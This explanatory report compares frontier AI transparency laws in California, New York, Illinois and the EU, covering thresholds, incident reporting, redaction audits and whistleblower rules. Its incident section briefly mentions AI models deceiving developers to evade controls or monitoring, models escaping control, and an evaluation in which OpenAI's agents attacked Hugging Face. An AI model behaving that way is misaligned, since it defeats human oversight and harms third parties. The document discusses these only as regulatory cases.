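The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and was the template for the other states' laws. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies, are large frontier developers and have additional duties.

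New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois AI Safety Law* briefing (2026) notes that Illinois delays some duties, including a yearly audit, until 2028.

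The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code meets the Act's requirements. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

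The table compares the rules. The state entries are based on the California law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
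| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report on each model at release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What the government gets | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus ownership details | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Safety framework; a report on each model; incident reports |
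| Which office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general for incidents and audits | European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline for other reports | Every three months for internal use, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | Framework within five business days of its confirmation; model report before the model goes on the market |
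| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | In published summaries, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Who sees the unredacted version | No outsider automatically | No outsider automatically | The auditor | The AI Office, for the framework |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU deadlines in the table come from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

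The safety framework that a large developer publishes in the states must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 sets no particular standard for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Because they must then follow what they wrote, they have a reason to make vague commitments that are hard to break. They can also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation,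 which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### What counts as an incident

The states define a critical safety incident so narrowly that a developer could lose its most valuable secret without having to report it. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly, the theft would not count. The definition doesn't include theft of a training method, although specialists consider methods harder to protect than weights. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would probably cover stolen weights whether or not anyone was hurt.

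A model's deception of its developer can also be an incident, but only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have qualified. The attack injured nobody and happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke deception.

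The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only cases where a frontier model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The laws exclude information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore doesn't have to treat a chatbot's summary of a public textbook as a catastrophic risk, but the exclusion doesn't cover a dangerous answer just because a competitor's model gives the same one.

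Under these definitions, Anthropic and OpenAI probably did not have to tell California about the encryption weaknesses they found in 2026. Finding a mathematical flaw is not an incident, and a researcher who uses a model to find one is supervising it. The companies told federal officials voluntarily.

### Checking what a company has redacted

In the three states, a developer decides what to redact. It must describe the type of information it removed and give its reasons, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Officials in California and New York don't automatically receive the full text. An attorney general who sued the developer could presumably obtain it, but would first need grounds for suspicion, and the evidence might be in the redacted passages.

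Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable duty. The auditor can read the unredacted version of everything the developer has published under the law. To limit leaks, the developer may require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the whole disclosure section, including the rule that redactions must be necessary, so the auditor could report that a developer had redacted too much.

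The company may redact the auditor's report, but within 30 days of receiving it must publish the redacted copy and send the same copy to the state. The law gives officials no right to demand the unredacted report, though it exempts any copy they do obtain from public records requests. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The audit covers only whether the company followed the disclosure rules and its own framework, which may be too weak to make the model safe.

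Companies that sign the Code must give the AI Office their unredacted framework, which the Office must treat as confidential. An American signatory therefore has to show European officials passages that it may withhold from California officials. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. That estimate could give officials advance warning of a capability without revealing technical details. Every additional recipient adds some risk of a leak, but a description of safety procedures would be much less useful to a rival than a training method.

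METR has tried a voluntary version of this check by reviewing redacted passages in one of Anthropic's risk reports. An outside reviewer who has read the redacted text can tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusion and whether the company had a good reason to hide it. But the public has to trust METR's competence and independence, whereas anyone with a computer could check Google's zero-knowledge proof about its quantum circuits.

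A review of redactions also can't detect an alarming test result that the company left out of the report altogether, because there is no redacted passage to check. The review is more useful when reviewers can also question staff and ask for other records, and when the company can't edit their conclusions.

### Why limits in FLOP go out of date

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, but the number in the law stays the same. If a model uses C operations, the legal limit is F, and algorithmic progress divides the requirement by g each year, a new model with the same ability will fall below the limit after:

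t = ln(C/F) / ln(g)

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses five times the limit in the state laws. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, the older estimate, a developer could train an equally capable model without triggering those laws after about 18 months (ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.46 years). At 6× a year, it would take 11 months. Getting under the EU's lower limit would take about three and a half years at 3× and just over two at 6×. Cheaper chips don't affect these times, because the limits are set in operations, not dollars.

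A capable model may need little compute to train. DeepSeek's updated R1 almost matched OpenAI's o1, but Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4% of the states' compute limit and less than half of the EU's.

The states require a developer to count the compute it uses for the first training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes, so it can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages. But the laws don't mention the compute a model uses to answer questions, which can also improve its results. They also don't expressly count the compute used to train another company's model whose outputs a developer copies. A developer that relies on this copying, called distillation, may therefore stay under the limit partly because the other company did the expensive training.

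The limit can also come to cover too many models. As budgets grow, more developers will pass 10²⁶ FLOP, some with models that are no longer among the most capable. Lowering the limit to include efficient new models would bring in even more older or less capable ones.

Lawmakers expected some of this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. New York's new office must include any recommended changes in its yearly report from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. These officials can only advise, so the legislatures would have to make any changes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it will have fallen about sixteenfold between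 July 2026, when Illinois passed its law, and the Illinois agency's first report.

The European Commission has more freedom. It can adjust the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above the threshold, though officials must first notice the model.

### Basing the rules on the company

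Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate companies rather than individual models, for example companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research and development. A company at the frontier would remain covered even if one of its new models took little compute to train. The approach also suits risks from a company's behavior, such as poor security or careless internal use, which may not depend on any single model.

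The states' $500 million test is also based on the company, but it measures revenue, and a company must pass the compute threshold as well. Revenue is a poor guide to secret research, because a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train powerful models and sell nothing. Under the state laws, it would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or send summaries of the risks from internal use. It would have to publish a report on a model only once it made that model available to someone else. A test based on spending would include this company, which is close to the secret project Kokotajlo fears.

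A test based on the cost of training one model would go out of date even faster than one based on compute. New York's original bill combined the 10²⁶ limit with a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.3×, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $26 million a year later.

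Rules that apply only to large companies miss dangers that come from small developers. A university laboratory might build a dangerous biological tool with as little compute as AlphaFold took. New York's law exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited universities, so it wouldn't cover such a tool built there even if the tool exceeded the law's compute limit. A spending test also wouldn't cover a few people who download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

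A spending test works best for early warning, because the companies with the largest budgets usually reach a costly capability first. Once the capability becomes cheap, too many people can build it for company reports to cover them all. Governments would then need to test particular kinds of model, such as biological design tools of any size, or control the materials needed to cause harm.

### What officials learn about unreleased models

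*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, argues that policymakers need to know about unreleased models because foreign spies may steal them and because a model used for research inside a company could cause harm before release. Delaney and Acharya want developers to tell the government what their internal models can do and how those models are protected.

The state laws meet this demand only in part. A developer must publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, appears to count. Using it only inside the company doesn't, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore use a model internally and have outsiders test it for months without having to tell the public about it.

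Large developers must also send officials a regular summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that discovered a capability just after sending one summary could therefore wait three months to mention it, which could be much of the time before an open-weight model catches up. The duty covers only assessments that the company has made. A large developer can't simply avoid making any, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages internal risks, but it has a lot of freedom over when and how thoroughly to do so.

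The public won't see these summaries, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. The states will publish yearly reports that combine incidents and omit company names, but these reports don't have to include anything from the summaries. Because there are so few frontier developers, even anonymous figures may reveal which company had an incident, so officials might leave out much.

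The information also may not reach people who can use it. California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois's emergency agency deal mainly with disasters, and New York's office is part of a financial regulator. New York's law expressly allows officials to pass summaries of internal risks to other government bodies. The California and Illinois laws allow similar sharing of incident reports but do not mention the summaries, and both limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A warning about an unreleased model's hacking ability could therefore stay in a state office that lacks the expertise to judge it.

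Federal secrecy may further reduce what developers must disclose under state law. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If a confidential testing agreement were a contract and barred a company from discussing the results, the company could argue that it didn't have to disclose them to California.

The EU Code covers models during development as well as after release. Signatories must run lighter tests at set points, such as when a model reaches a certain amount of compute or more people get access to it. They must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market, and in some cases at other times. A model that a company never intends to sell might therefore go a long time without a full assessment, even if the company relies on it to build its next model.

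### Voluntary reports and STREAM

Companies published information about their models before any of these laws required it. The usual format is a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, test results and safeguards at release. The three states let developers put the required information in a system card, so much of what companies once volunteered is now compulsory for large developers in California. These developers still largely decide how much detail to give.

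Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports under the policy it rewrote in February 2026. A system card accompanies a new model, whereas a Risk Report assesses the dangers of the company's models more broadly. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Regular reports can reveal problems unrelated to a release, such as the security weaknesses Anthropic admitted in its August report.

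Anthropic can change the policy, but what it publishes still has legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including voluntary ones, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The rule discourages a company from claiming that a dangerous model is safe, but does less to keep it from saying nothing about the danger.

Readers also need enough detail to judge the tests. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a report should contain about tests for chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. A developer should explain:

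- which threat the test relates to
- how it built and scored the test
- how it tried to bring out the model's full ability
- how well the model did
- how well people did on the same test, where there is a comparison
- how the results affected its judgement of the risk

A model's score means little without a human score for comparison. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. It might help someone with less training than a specialist if specialists average 40%, but it might mislead that person if specialists average 95%. The developer can publish both scores without publishing the questions.

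Some details would be dangerous to publish, such as a test question that describes how to make a virus spread more easily. STREAM does not require developers to reveal hazardous information, but they should say when they have left something out. Readers can then distinguish a deliberate omission from a test that the company never ran. Some risk remains even under this standard, because attackers can infer from a high score that the model may be worth stealing or misusing.

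STREAM assesses how clearly a developer reports its tests, but a clearly reported test may still be poor. It began with chemistry and biology, while the most prominent capabilities of 2026 involve hacking and cryptography. A similar standard for hacking would have to treat hazardous details differently, because many software flaws are safe to publish once fixed.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

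An employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a company's reports are incomplete. California forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from punishing them for doing so. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

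Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. Illinois has nearly the same rules and adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients. New York's final law omits whistleblower protection, according to MultiState, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

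The special protection in California and Illinois covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices during other work that a model has escaped its controls might not qualify. General whistleblower laws still protect other employees who report violations, but hiding a capability may not violate any law. A federal trade secrets law has a similar gap. It protects people who reveal a secret to the government in confidence, but only when they do so to report or help investigate a suspected violation.

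The state laws on AI also don't protect an employee who goes to a journalist. This keeps dangerous details out of the press, but it leaves the employee with few options if officials ignore a warning. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the Code leaves in place, does protect some public disclosures, for example when a person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

Tighter secrecy inside a company makes these protections less useful because fewer employees can notice and report a danger, and those who can may be the most committed to the project.

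### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have compared how much companies disclose. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what it discloses about the model itself, and how people use it after release. Companies could supply information, and for those that didn't, the researchers searched public documents.

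The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and the effects of their models after release.

Part of the fall in the average comes from changes in the index. The researchers introduced new indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has made companies more open.

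A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company is hiding dangers. Companies earn points on the index for disclosing training data and compute, which helps outsiders investigate copyright issues and environmental effects but also helps rivals copy a model. IBM's models are not among the most capable, so it gives up less by describing how it built them. OpenAI or Anthropic could say nothing about data and methods, score poorly, and still tell the public what their models can do. Readers would need separate scores for dangerous-capability tests, internal use and incidents to judge whether they do.
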